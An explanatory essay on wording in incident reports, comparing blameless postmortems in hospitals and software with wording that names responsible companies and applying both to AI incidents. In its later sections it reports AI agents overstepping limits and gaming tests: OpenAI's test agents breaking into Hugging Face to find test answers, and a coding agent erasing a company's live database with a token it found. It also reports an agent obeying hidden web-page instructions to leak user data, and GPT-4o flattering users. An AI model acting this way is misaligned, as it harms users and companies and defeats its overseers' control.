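# Blame-free and accountable language in AI incident reports

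## What incident reports are and how their wording assigns blame

An incident report is a written account of an event in which a system or service caused harm or broke one of its limits. Many reporting schemes also accept reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Hospitals and airlines have collected such reports for decades. AI companies, regulators and volunteer-run databases started much later, and they still disagree about what counts as an AI incident.

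Two traditions differ on how an incident report should describe what happened and who did it. Blame-free wording, which comes from hospitals and aviation, describes an event and its causes without faulting a person. Its supporters expect it to bring in more candid reports. Accountable wording states which organisation or role made the decisions that led to the event. Its supporters worry that softer language hides those decisions. Which wording fits depends a good deal on the report's purpose and who is writing it.

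### Four purposes, one text

People use incident reports to learn how to prevent a repeat, to warn others who run the same risk, to enforce rules and to compensate victims. The World Health Organization's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) gives a similar list for hospitals: public accountability, a response to patients and families, alerts, an indicator of risk, and learning. It adds that some of these functions conflict. When a hospital uses its reporting system mainly for accountability, staff become afraid and report less.

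The clash arises because readers need different things. A warning has to go out fast, often before anyone knows the cause, and "check the settings on this pump" may be enough. A safety team wants the cause, including embarrassing details that only the person involved can supply. An inspector wants a rule, a date and a responsible party, while a victim's lawyer looks for the injury, its cost and someone who must pay. Embarrassing details that help the safety team also help the lawyer, so a writer who expects both to read the report has good reason to leave them out.

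In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and concluded that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare. They cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if courts could not obtain them. The survey measured intentions rather than behavior, but its result is consistent with that conclusion.

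The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), an influential American report on medical error, proposed two reporting systems. A mandatory one would cover deaths and serious injuries, with results made public. A voluntary one would collect confidential reports of near misses and minor harm, with legal protection for what people wrote. The institute had interviewed officials in 13 states with reporting programmes and found that few programmes combined their reports to look for trends. They investigated individual events and sometimes ordered corrections. A lack of money and staff partly explains why so few looked for trends, so the interviews do not prove that enforcement reduces learning.

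Enforcement can also reduce harm even when people learn little from the reports. Wei and Heim describe research on American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because companies took more care to avoid breaches they would have to report.

The purpose of AI incident reports is still unsettled. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main reporting templates and finds that they request different information because their designers disagree about what a report is for. The European Commission's form includes the question "What went wrong with the system?" and leaves the definitive cause to a later report. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks from the outset whether the cause was human error, intentional misuse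 or overreliance on the system. The hoped-for benefits in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) are continuous learning, a smaller information gap between government and industry, and joint work on fixes.

### Who is writing

Employees who report an incident internally are usually writing to people with power over them. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008), a handbook for nurses, describes clinicians who fear discipline, malpractice suits and the shame of having made a mistake. A detailed report can expose them to legal action over an event they could have concealed. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a later scoping review, reports that nurses in the studies it covered worried about demotion, lost pay and lost jobs. According to *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated,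 and Learned From*, a review of the English health service, many participants in mental health focus groups believed that reports existed mainly to assign blame.

An organisation that reports on itself has different worries and far more control over the facts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a company's own incident reports could damage its reputation by linking it with unsafe products, and suggests confidential reporting as a remedy. Fear of such damage can lead companies to stay silent or to word their reports carefully. Wei and Heim recount that when the American road safety regulator was unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed and answered questions in misleading and confusing language. One later recalled vehicles for exactly the problems the regulator had identified.

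Patients, journalists and the volunteers who run AI incident databases risk less by recording a failure than those responsible for it, but they also have less information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that these databases depend on public reports and voluntary submissions, while developers and deployers (the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them) can collect comprehensive data on their own. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, as of May 2024. The underlying reports came largely from American and British news outlets.

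Outsiders still see things that insiders miss. Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *Getting the whole story*, matched patients' complaints with staff reports at a large London hospital and found 446 events that both sides described. In 46% of them, the two accounts contradicted each other about why the problem occurred. Staff filed more than a quarter of the reports only because a patient had raised a concern. These events make up 0.6% of the hospital's staff reports, and patients who complain are more likely than others to dispute the official story, so disagreement is probably less common across all incidents.

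Because reporters differ, a soft word such as "unintended" can have opposite effects in different reports. A nurse who writes that she gave the wrong drug unintentionally is writing to an employer who knows her name and can dismiss her. The employer can read the drug chart, check the staffing that night and question her, so it loses little by accepting the word. Without that reassurance, she might not report the error at all.

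The word "unintended" shields the nurse from someone more powerful than her. A company that uses it to describe its product's failure is writing to regulators and customers who know much less than it does and depend on it for the facts. They cannot read its logs or ask who approved the release. Hardly anyone suspected the company of wanting the failure. Regulators and customers want to know what its managers knew and decided beforehand, and "unintended" shields the company from them by leaving that out.

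An engineer who writes up a failure for her manager is in much the same position as the nurse, even if she works for a very large AI developer. It is consistent to word her internal report gently and the company's public account of the same event more bluntly.

### Blame, accountability and legal liability

Arguments about wording often treat blame, accountability and legal liability as the same thing. Blame is a judgement that an event reflects badly on someone's character, motives or competence. Accountability means having to answer for a decision or task, which includes explaining it and helping to fix any problems. Legal liability is a duty under the law to pay compensation or bear a penalty.

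Parker and Davies (2020), in *No Blame No Gain?*, separate blame from accountability with an invented case. Dr Jackson is on his third day on a busy, understaffed ward. He prescribes penicillin without checking for allergies, and the patient turns out to be allergic. He knew that such allergies exist and could have checked, so he had enough knowledge and control to be answerable. He should reflect on what he did and accept more training if he needs it. The pressure on him was severe, though, and the mistake says little about his character. Parker and Davies conclude that he is accountable and that nobody should blame or punish him. (They call this kind of answerability "liability responsibility", a term from philosophy that has nothing to do with courts.)

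People can also be blamed when they did nothing wrong. Suppose a nurse sets a pump correctly, the pump malfunctions, and her colleagues shun her. She could not have foreseen or prevented the failure, and no court would hold her liable. In many legal systems, a hospital can be liable without being to blame, because it has to pay for its employees' negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. A company can also pay without publicly accounting for what it did. Wei and Heim mention manufacturers that have used confidential settlements to keep product defects out of public view.

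On a well-supported view in philosophy, being responsible for something just means being a fit target for praise or blame, which makes accountability hard to separate from blame. Parker and Davies reply that a good excuse can remove the blame without removing the responsibility, but they concede that busy hospitals may lose sight of the distinction. Similarly, when an investigator names a company only to show who made a decision, readers may take the sentence as an accusation.

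### Five choices

The event label is the noun for what happened, such as error, incident, breach or unintended action. A label can imply a finding. In the World Health Organization's glossary, an "adverse event" is preventable harm to a patient, while an "adverse reaction" is unpreventable harm that occurred although staff followed the correct process. A clerk who chooses between these terms decides, perhaps unknowingly, the main question of the investigation, which is whether the harm could have been prevented.

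Attribution covers the words a report uses for who or what acted, which may be a person, a machine or AI model, a company, or nobody. It is easy to confuse with the choice between active and passive voice. "The overdose was given by a nurse" is passive but gives the role of the person who acted, while "The patient received an overdose" is active and names nobody. Writers can therefore avoid the passive and still not say who acted, although the passive is convenient for those who want to leave someone out.

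Words about intent range from "unintended" to "reckless". Sometimes the reporting form supplies them. England's health service defines a patient safety incident as "any unintended or unexpected incident which could have, or did, lead to harm", so readers learn nothing about a particular case from the word "unintended". "Reckless" is a much more serious word because it can decide whether someone is punished under a just culture, which spares honest mistakes but not gross negligence or deliberate violations.

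Hedges qualify how certain or serious something is. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm, which is sensible because its editors work from news stories. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification scheme that marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". Using such words is honest while the facts are still being established, but evasive afterward.

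Severity is harder to determine. Van Dael and colleagues examined 78 events that patients described as causing major harm or death. Staff had recorded 69% of them as low harm, no harm or a near miss. Staff usually write soon after an event and patients look back on it later, so part of the gap may be harm that had not yet appeared when staff wrote their reports.

### One overdose in four versions

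Suppose a doctor prescribes 1 mg of morphine through an infusion pump and a nurse enters 10 mg. The pump has a dose limit that would have blocked the entry, but managers switched it off months earlier because false alarms were slowing work on the wards. The patient stops breathing but recovers after two days in intensive care. Each version below changes one wording choice from the one before it.

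> Medication error. A nurse gave the patient 10 mg of morphine instead of 1 mg.

The report gives the drug, the size of the mistake and the role of the person who made it. It is accurate and contains no words of blame, but it doesn't mention that the pump had no dose limit. The obvious remedy is therefore to retrain the nurse, which leaves her colleagues using pumps that accept a tenfold overdose.

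> Medication error. The hospital, which had switched off the dose limit on its pumps, gave the patient 10 mg of morphine instead of 1 mg.

The event is the same, but the wording now attributes it to the hospital and its decision instead of the nurse. Other hospitals with the same pumps now know what to check, and the patient's family knows whom to ask for an explanation. However, the new wording omits the slip at the keypad, which a pump designer would want to know about. "The hospital" is also vague. If the head of pharmacy made the decision, naming that role would tell a reader more, but it would also single out one identifiable person.

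> The hospital had switched off the dose limit on its pumps and unintentionally gave the patient 10 mg of morphine instead of 1 mg.

The new word concerns intent. It is true of the overdose, but managers switched off the dose limit on purpose, so a hurried reader may wrongly think the whole affair was an accident. The same adverb would have been more useful in the version about the nurse, since a deliberate morphine overdose is a crime and she is the one the police would question.

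> Adverse reaction. The hospital, which had switched off the dose limit on its pumps, unintentionally gave the patient 10 mg of morphine instead of 1 mg.

This label is wrong by the World Health Organization's definitions, because the nurse keyed in the wrong dose and the harm was preventable. Readers can see that from the full sentence, but analysts who work with thousands of reports often sort them by label first, so anyone counting preventable harm that way will miss this case.

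## The case for blame-free wording

The case for blame-free wording rests on a theory of why accidents happen, which the psychologist James Reason summarised for doctors in *Human error* (2000). He distinguished two ways of explaining an accident. The person approach blames the nurse, pilot or engineer who made the last mistake, and attributes the mistake to carelessness, forgetfulness or poor motivation. The usual remedies are discipline, retraining and another written procedure. The system approach assumes that people make mistakes even in the best organisations, so an investigator should ask why the defences against those mistakes failed.

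Reason compared those defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Alarms, procedures and watchful colleagues all have holes, and harm follows when the holes line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are slips and rule violations by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Others come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers, builders and senior managers introduced earlier, sometimes through decisions that were reasonable at the time. In the morphine overdose described above, the nurse's slip at the keypad was an active failure and the missing dose limit was a latent condition. Nobody could have predicted the slip, but anyone who checked the pumps could have found the missing limit months before the overdose.

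Under Reason's theory, people still cause accidents, but an investigator has to look beyond the staff at the bedside to the people who set up the ward. Reason remarked that managers benefit when an inquiry separates a worker's unsafe act from the institution's responsibility. His theory therefore gives little support to a hospital or company that wants its own decisions left out of the report.

### From hospitals to software

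Reason's earlier work had reached medicine through Lucian Leape, a health policy researcher at Harvard. In *Error in Medicine* (1994), Leape argued that doctors learned to see an error as a failure of character, and so hid their mistakes or shifted the blame. Hospitals relied on training and punishment, on the assumption that good enough staff would not make mistakes. Leape cited a study of an intensive care unit that recorded 1.7 errors per patient per day, out of about 178 acts of care, so staff were already getting 99% of them right. There was little to gain from telling them to be more careful, yet a 1% failure rate would be too high for aviation or nuclear power.

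Leape later sat on the Institute of Medicine committee that wrote *To Err Is Human*. The report concluded that medical error was not a "bad apple" problem, and gave the example of wards that stocked full-strength drugs that are toxic unless diluted. It said that people must still be vigilant and answer for their actions. It combined this gentler approach to staff with a call for outside pressure to make errors costly for hospitals.

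Software companies took up the idea about a decade later. John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy described its "blameless postmortems" in *Learning from Failure at Etsy* (2012). A postmortem is a written account of an outage or other failure, its causes and the repairs that should follow. Google adopted the same principle. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), credits health care and avionics with inventing it. The principle was easier to try in software because an engineer who briefly takes down a shopping site rarely faces a court or a licensing board, so a company could promise not to punish people without waiting for a change in the law.

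### The argument and its evidence

Supporters first argue that the people closest to a failure know most about it. Hospital research gives this claim some support. When Leape and colleagues (1995) investigated drug errors, staff took part willingly and identified the underlying faults. The most common fault was that staff could not easily get information about the drug or the patient when they needed it. Such knowledge has limits, though. A nurse can describe the keypad and the interruption but may not know why managers switched off the dose limit.

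Fear then keeps these people quiet. Allspaw describes a cycle in which a company punishes an engineer, other engineers stop trusting managers and leave out details, managers lose touch with how the work is done, and hidden hazards cause more errors. In *Creating Safety Systems in Health Care Organizations*, a chapter of *To Err Is Human*, the Institute of Medicine stated flatly that staff fail to report the vast majority of errors because they fear punishment. That is also an empirical claim, and it is much stronger than Leape's evidence supports. He cited a study in which only half of junior hospital doctors had discussed their most significant mistake with a senior doctor. Embarrassment could explain that just as well as fear of punishment. Hospital reporting figures, which a later section examines, are a better test.

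Once someone has named a culprit, the search for causes tends to stop. Etsy's (2016) guide to running incident review meetings describes an engineer, Phil, whose change caused a nine-minute outage. "This is on me," he told his colleagues, who were relieved and ready to write "engineer error" in the report. The person running the meeting asked him to retrace his steps before the release. Phil brought up the page of automatic test results, where he had read the number of failed tests as zero. A colleague read it as eight. The page used an italic font with slashed zeros, and most people in the room had misread the number too.

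Phil blamed himself, though nobody had accused him, and this nearly ended the inquiry. Etsy chose the story to promote its method, so it illustrates how blame can cut an investigation short but can't establish how often that happens.

Finally, if the hazard lies in a font or a pump, replacing the person who made the error leaves it in place, and the next engineer will face it too. How often hazards lie in equipment rather than people is an empirical question. Reason argued that the same circumstances provoke similar errors whoever is on duty. He cited work on aviation maintenance that classed some 90% of quality lapses as blameless, although he did not explain how that judgement was made. Some people are themselves the hazard, and replacing them may be the right response.

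The conclusion also depends on a value judgement that preventing future failures matters more than punishing someone for a past one. A bereaved family may accept all the facts and still disagree with that judgement.

Even if every step of the argument holds, it mainly supports a policy of not punishing people. Wording matters because it signals whether that policy exists. A form headed "learning event" will not reassure a nurse whose hospital dismisses people for drug errors. *From blame to blameless*, by engineers at the business software company Salesforce, gives words a larger role. It recommends replacing "postmortem" with "retrospective", because nobody died and "postmortem" makes people anxious. The change could reduce embarrassment, but it won't do much for someone who expects to lose their job.

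### Writing a blameless postmortem

Allspaw asks the engineers involved to write down what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected and assumed, and how they understood events as they unfolded. The aim is to find out why an action made sense to the person who took it. "He should have checked the test results" doesn't help explain why Phil acted as he did, because he had checked them.

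The timeline should start before the incident and run forward. *The Blameless Postmortem*, a guide from PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, explains that people who know the outcome see it as predictable, even when there was little basis for predicting it. PagerDuty also recommends asking "what" and "how" questions. People can answer "What did you think was happening?" with information, whereas "Why did you do that?" forces them to justify themselves.

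The next part covers the conditions that allowed the failure. A later Google workbook chapter, also titled *Postmortem Culture*, describes a real case. Google staff were retiring a rack of servers when the automated process failed partway, so they ran it again. By then the list of machines to retire was empty, and the software treated an empty list as including every machine. Within minutes, it erased the disks of all Google's servers of that type worldwide. Users noticed only a slight delay, because other data centres took over the traffic.

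Google presents a deliberately bad postmortem of this event beside a good one. The bad version holds one engineer solely responsible, uses the phrase "careless ignorance" and proposes to "make humans less error-prone". The good version explains the gaps in the software and proposes limits on how many servers a single command can affect. Each repair has an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a verifiable end state. Google lists missing ownership among the bad version's faults, arguing that declaring an owner creates accountability.

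A blameless postmortem can therefore mention people. Google's *Example Postmortem*, which describes an invented outage of a Shakespeare search service, does so repeatedly. At 15:01, an engineer with the username docbrown declares an incident and puts jennifer in command. At 15:21, the two decide to add capacity. All nine follow-up tasks have a named owner.

However, fewer names appear around the mistakes. The entry for 15:34 reads "found order-of-magnitude error in whiteboard calculations", without identifying who did them. The document also omits who wrote or reviewed the faulty code behind the outage. PagerDuty goes further and wants writers to refer to an unspecified responder, since anyone could have made the same mistake. Outside readers, unlike colleagues, can't look up the missing names.

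With a few details added, the morphine overdose might look like this as a blameless postmortem:

> On 3 March, the head of pharmacy switched off the dose limit on all pumps because false alarms were slowing work on the wards. The notice went to ward managers but not to nurses. At 14:05 on 9 June, a nurse entered 10 mg of morphine instead of 1 mg, believing that the pump would reject an unsafe dose. At 14:20, the patient stopped breathing. The ward team restored breathing and moved the patient to intensive care. The incident happened partly because the pumps had no dose limit and nurses did not know this. The head of pharmacy will restore the limit, with fewer false alarms, by 1 July. Starting today, the director of nursing will make sure that nurses receive all notices about pump settings.

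The text contains no accusations, but a reader still learns who removed the limit and why, what the nurse believed when she pressed the keys, and who has to put things right.

### When nobody owns the repair

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who support the practice. The software blog The Friday Deploy, in *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*, describes teams whose meetings stay polite but don't lead to any fixes. In some teams, a person who starts to explain a colleague's mistake is told that "we can't talk about what Chuck did". Others record "human error" as the cause and promise to take more care next time.

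J. Paul Reed, a consultant, argues in *Blameless postmortems don't work. Here's what does* that no postmortem is truly blameless, because people blame others, or themselves, to relieve discomfort. He wants teams to be "blame-aware", which means admitting the urge to blame, allowing some expression of it and then moving on to repairs. Reed's claim that people evolved to blame rests largely on a TED talk, but his account of one company is more useful. Its managers could not understand why their postmortems kept going badly, until it emerged that a senior vice president held weekly meetings where staff had to "take responsibility" for outages. Teams arrived at their postmortems looking for someone else to blame, and no wording in the written report could have made up for those meetings.

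Google responds to the worry about repairs by managing them like any other work. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) is about getting follow-up tasks done. In its workbook, Google warns against rewarding engineers for writing postmortems but not for finishing the repairs. Three years after the erased disks, a similar incident took many of the same kind of servers out of service, and Google credits the earlier repairs with greatly limiting the damage. This is some evidence that blameless reports can lead to real work, although Google is judging its own practice. It gives no figures for its broader claim that the practice has led to fewer outages.

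In medicine, the objection was more about individual accountability than about repairs. Leape and Berwick (2005), in *Five Years After To Err Is Human*, noted complaints that the emphasis on systems would weaken doctors' accountability. Wachter and Pronovost, two leaders of the patient safety movement, later addressed this concern in *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (2009). They accepted that most errors come from well-meaning staff in faulty systems, but argued that some behaviour calls for penalties. Their main example was failure to wash hands.

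Wachter explained the choice in *Physician accountability for violation of safety rules* (2009), a post on The Health Care Blog. At most hospitals, staff cleaned their hands between 30% and 70% of the times they should have, even with gel dispensers every few steps. When Wachter asked what hospitals were doing about it, the answer was always that they were trying to fix the system. His own hospital would suspend him for failing to sign his discharge notes, but he could leave his hands unwashed for five years without consequence.

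According to *Medical Error and Individual Accountability* (Neerukonda, 2011), the two doctors proposed penalties, such as losing the right to practise at the hospital for a week or two, only after education and counselling had failed. They did not want to punish ignorance or a single lapse. The same rules would apply to doctors, nurses and technicians. They called "no blame" a tool, not a moral imperative. They also warned that if doctors invoked it automatically, regulators and legislators would conclude that the profession was protecting its members and would impose blunter rules.

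Some replies questioned whether hospitals had stopped blaming people. The medical blogger doctorrw (2009) thought hospitals had slid further into a culture of blame, and that the dispute arose because people confused blame with accountability. *"No Blame" Doesn't Mean "No Accountability"* (Lean Blog, 2009) largely agreed with Wachter but added that if staff skip a step because they lack time, managers have a duty to find them the time. Neerukonda contrasted the proposed penalties with the surgeon Atul Gawande's suggestion that the whole care team should answer for results, like a pit crew.

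Wachter and Pronovost are persuasive about hand washing, but their point weakens the argument from candour only a little. A hospital can check through colleagues or a camera whether a doctor uses the gel, so it doesn't need a confession and loses little information by punishing a refusal. After a slip at a keypad, though, often only the person who made it can explain what the screen looked like at that moment, and a threat of punishment may keep them from explaining it.

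### What carries over to AI

Many possible AI failures resemble the slip at the keypad, because the company holds the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) that encounters hidden instructions on a web page and sends a user's private information to a stranger. The user may never notice, and anyone who does can't tell whether the developer failed to filter out malicious text or the agent misunderstood its task. The answer is in the agent's activity logs and the model's written reasoning.

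Logs are sometimes not enough to establish what caused an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company said that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. Naming the engineer behind one of those changes would have explained very little. Investigators would want to hear any doubts the team had before the release, but people are unlikely to volunteer them if they could lose their jobs for doing so.

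Legal uncertainty is another reason not to keep records at all. The Institute of Medicine warned that fear of having to hand over documents in court could weaken hospitals' motivation to detect and analyse errors. An AI company's lawyers could reason the same way, and unsettled law makes them more cautious because they can't predict which records will do harm. This is an inference from medicine, and it would be much weaker if the law required companies to keep logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and deployers retain such data and give it to investigators on request. But such a rule wouldn't necessarily require engineers to explain what they suspected when they read the logs.

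Supporters of safe harbours extend the argument from employees to companies, which may also stay silent if they expect a penalty. Under the system approach, the report must still include the company's decisions, because they are among the latent conditions. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI developers set an acceptable level of risk implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, and that most outsiders can't tell what that level is. It proposes that each major risk have a named "risk owner" inside the company. A blameless report on a failed release could then state which risk owner accepted the remaining danger, what the tests had found by then and who must now change the safeguards.

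## The case for wording that names the responsible company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were looking for the answers to their test. Politicians, journalists and campaigners called them "rogue", while OpenAI described their actions as "misaligned", a term for a model that pursues something other than what its developer or user intended.

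Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling AI agents "misaligned" or "rogue". They argue that a model has no intent of its own and that its outputs result from human decisions. People at OpenAI set the agents' goals and the limits on what they could do. An investigator who starts by asking why the model misbehaved may accept the company's claim that the event was strange and unforeseeable, and so help its legal defence. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to start with what the company decided. Their advice was immediately relevant to a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (the American consumer protection agency) and several state attorneys general, who were already investigating.

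### Treating the model as a hazard

A report published at Princeton University proposes the term "AI model hazards", which it defines as conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards, for which a company can be held responsible like any other business. In industrial safety, a hazard is something dangerous that somebody has a duty to contain, such as a flammable gas. After an explosion, inspectors ask who maintained the valves, who heard the alarm and who kept the plant running.

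For the Hugging Face break-in, this approach leads investigators to ask why OpenAI's staff loosened the rules for some tests, and why they restarted the tests two days after an alert showed that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system. Investigators can look for the answers in emails and meeting notes without needing a theory of machine motives.

A weakness of the term "AI model hazard" is that it includes a finding. A company could take every reasonable precaution and still have an incident, but investigators who use the term on the first day have already decided that the company's safeguards failed. Similarly, a clerk who writes "adverse reaction" has decided that nobody could have prevented the harm.

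Nguyen and colleagues draw on *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. A fraudster might ask a model for an email that urges someone to click on a link, and the text may look just like ordinary marketing. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so it can't refuse such requests without refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety depends on context and that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners. They add that treating safety as a property of the model is convenient for companies, because they would then be liable only when a model's own safety guarantees failed.

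The essay gives limited support to the case against "misaligned". It is mainly about people misusing models, and nobody misused OpenAI's agents. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument applied "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its developer did not intend. That is closer to what happened at Hugging Face. They also denied that aligning models was useless. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some fixes belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

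Someone who accepts the whole argument still has to decide which company to name. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) said that the law had no clear answer. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the question is a real mystery, and think companies want enforcers to struggle with it. They have a point in the Hugging Face case because, as *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) points out, OpenAI both developed the models and ran the tests.

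Other incidents involve several companies. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was a product of the coding company Cursor and ran on a Claude model from the developer Anthropic. While working on something else, it found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider and used it to erase the company's live database. A report that named only one of these four businesses would mislead. Readers need to know who left the token where the agent could find it and who let the token delete live data, and these may be different companies.

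### Leaving out whoever acted

Wording can shield a developer by leaving out the actor, by making the model the actor, or by presenting a foreseeable failure as unprecedented. Leaving out the actor is the simplest way, and some of the best evidence about when people do it comes from doctors.

In *Choosing Your Words Carefully* (2006), Thomas Gallagher and colleagues surveyed 2,637 doctors in the United States and Canada. Each doctor read one of four scenarios about a serious error and chose which scripted statements they would give the patient. In one scenario, a handwritten "U" for "units" looked like a zero, and the patient received ten times the intended dose of insulin. Across all four scenarios, 56% of doctors chose statements that mentioned the adverse event but not the error, while 42% would say outright that an error had occurred. About 19% would volunteer nothing about the cause,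 and 63% would give no specific information about preventing a repeat.

When the error was more obvious and the patient was likely to notice it anyway, 51% of the doctors said they would mention it, compared with 32% when it was less obvious. Patients who depended most on the doctor for the facts were therefore less likely to get them. Specialty mattered even more, since 58% of medical specialists but only 19% of surgeons said they would mention the error. These are answers to a questionnaire, and doctors may speak differently to real patients. Still, "adverse event" was accurate in every scenario, so a doctor could use it without lying.

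Regulators depend on an AI developer for facts in much the same way. OpenAI wrote that its models were "operating under reduced safeguards", which is true but omits who reduced them. Nguyen and colleagues found in OpenAI's longer technical report that the company had deliberately loosened its rules for certain work. That information was public, but anyone who read only the summary would have missed that the company chose to reduce the safeguards.

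### Blaming the model, or the nearest person

Critics think "rogue" names the wrong actor. Singh argues that the word presents the agents' autonomy as the cause of the breach and so obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that allowed it. One of those conditions was poor communication. Weeks earlier, security staff had noticed agents using a shared software service as a message board and advised that the test did not need to stop. The people who led a later security response did not know about the message board.

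Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) go furthest in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They criticise a United Nations scientific panel's brief on the incident, which included the sentence "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory was the shared software service). In their view, the system did exactly what OpenAI had built it to do. It had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and few enforced rules, so a harmful shortcut was the logical route. The panel had explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for behaviour that followed from "deliberate corporate choices". Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel did not follow its own caution when it wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward, for the benefit of the group.

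Writing about agents without such verbs is hard, and the critics use them too. Nguyen and colleagues write that agents exchanged messages and took part in the intrusion. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter from campaign groups and academics, states both that the incident "arose from decisions OpenAI made" and that the system "escaped". Brinsa mocks people who write that systems "decide", then writes that the agent at PocketOS "decided on its own" to fix a problem. Readers need to know which system did what. The critics' case is stronger as a demand that reports also cover the people who gave the agent access and chose to keep it running.

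In other accidents, a person takes the blame for the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but operators believed it was shut because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Many accounts nevertheless emphasised the operators' mistakes.

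The morphine report that mentions only the nurse's slip puts her in the same position. Supporters of blame-free wording and of accountable wording would both object to that report. An employee who has to approve an AI agent's actions faster than anyone could check them is at similar risk. When the blame falls on the model instead, no employee suffers, but nobody has much reason to dispute the account, whereas a nurse who is blamed can hire a lawyer to contest it.

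Medicine has also argued about wording that describes the person who acted as a victim. In 2000, the doctor Albert Wu wrote in the *BMJ* that clinicians who suffer after making a serious mistake are "second victims". The term caught on, but in *Abandon the term "second victim"* (2019), Melissa Clarkson and colleagues asked the profession to drop it. Three of the four writers had lost a child after failures in medical care. They argued that clinicians and hospitals who call themselves victims encourage the belief that harm to patients is bad luck that nobody could have prevented.

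Some doctors replied that the need behind the term "second victim" was real. Gómez-Durán and colleagues wrote to the *BMJ* that neglecting the second victim would not help harmed patients or make care safer. Wu and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Adverse Events on Clinicians*, defended the term as memorable and urgent. Clarkson and colleagues offered no measurements of what the term leads people to believe, so their claim is plausible but unproven. But the replies don't refute it, because a hospital could still provide counselling without using the term.

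Saying that a company's agent "went rogue" also makes the company look like a victim. The company chose the test conditions, so it has a much weaker claim to sympathy than an engineer who can't sleep after the incident.

### Calling a foreseeable failure unprecedented

OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026). "Unprecedented" may well be accurate. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in *Fortune* that it was the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. But Toner (2026) also called it an open secret that AI developers had long expected such an incident. An unprecedented event can still be foreseeable, and courts usually give more weight to foreseeability when deciding whether a company was negligent.

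Public warnings preceded the incident. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. METR's May 2026 report documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping from test environments. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, mentions media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training methods could lead to incidents like this one.

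General warnings don't show that a particular test is about to go wrong, but Nguyen and colleagues have more specific evidence. From OpenAI's own disclosures, they calculate that about nine weeks passed between the first signs of trouble in these tests and the company's final shutdown of the models. Whatever OpenAI could have foreseen in May, it knew when it restarted the tests in July that its agents had broken into one of its own systems.

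### What "misaligned" explains

Researchers who study model behaviour reply that the company's decisions explain only part of such an incident. Weak safeguards make a break-in possible but don't explain why a model attempts one. In the same test, a different model might have reported that it could not finish. OpenAI's account gives this view some support, because the company was testing several models and attributes the incident primarily to one of them, an unreleased research model. But that model was also highly capable, so perhaps the others would have done the same if they could.

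Toner wrote that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent such incidents, but Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled its agents. Both could be right, because a company can stop a test even if nobody can reliably train a model never to attempt a break-in.

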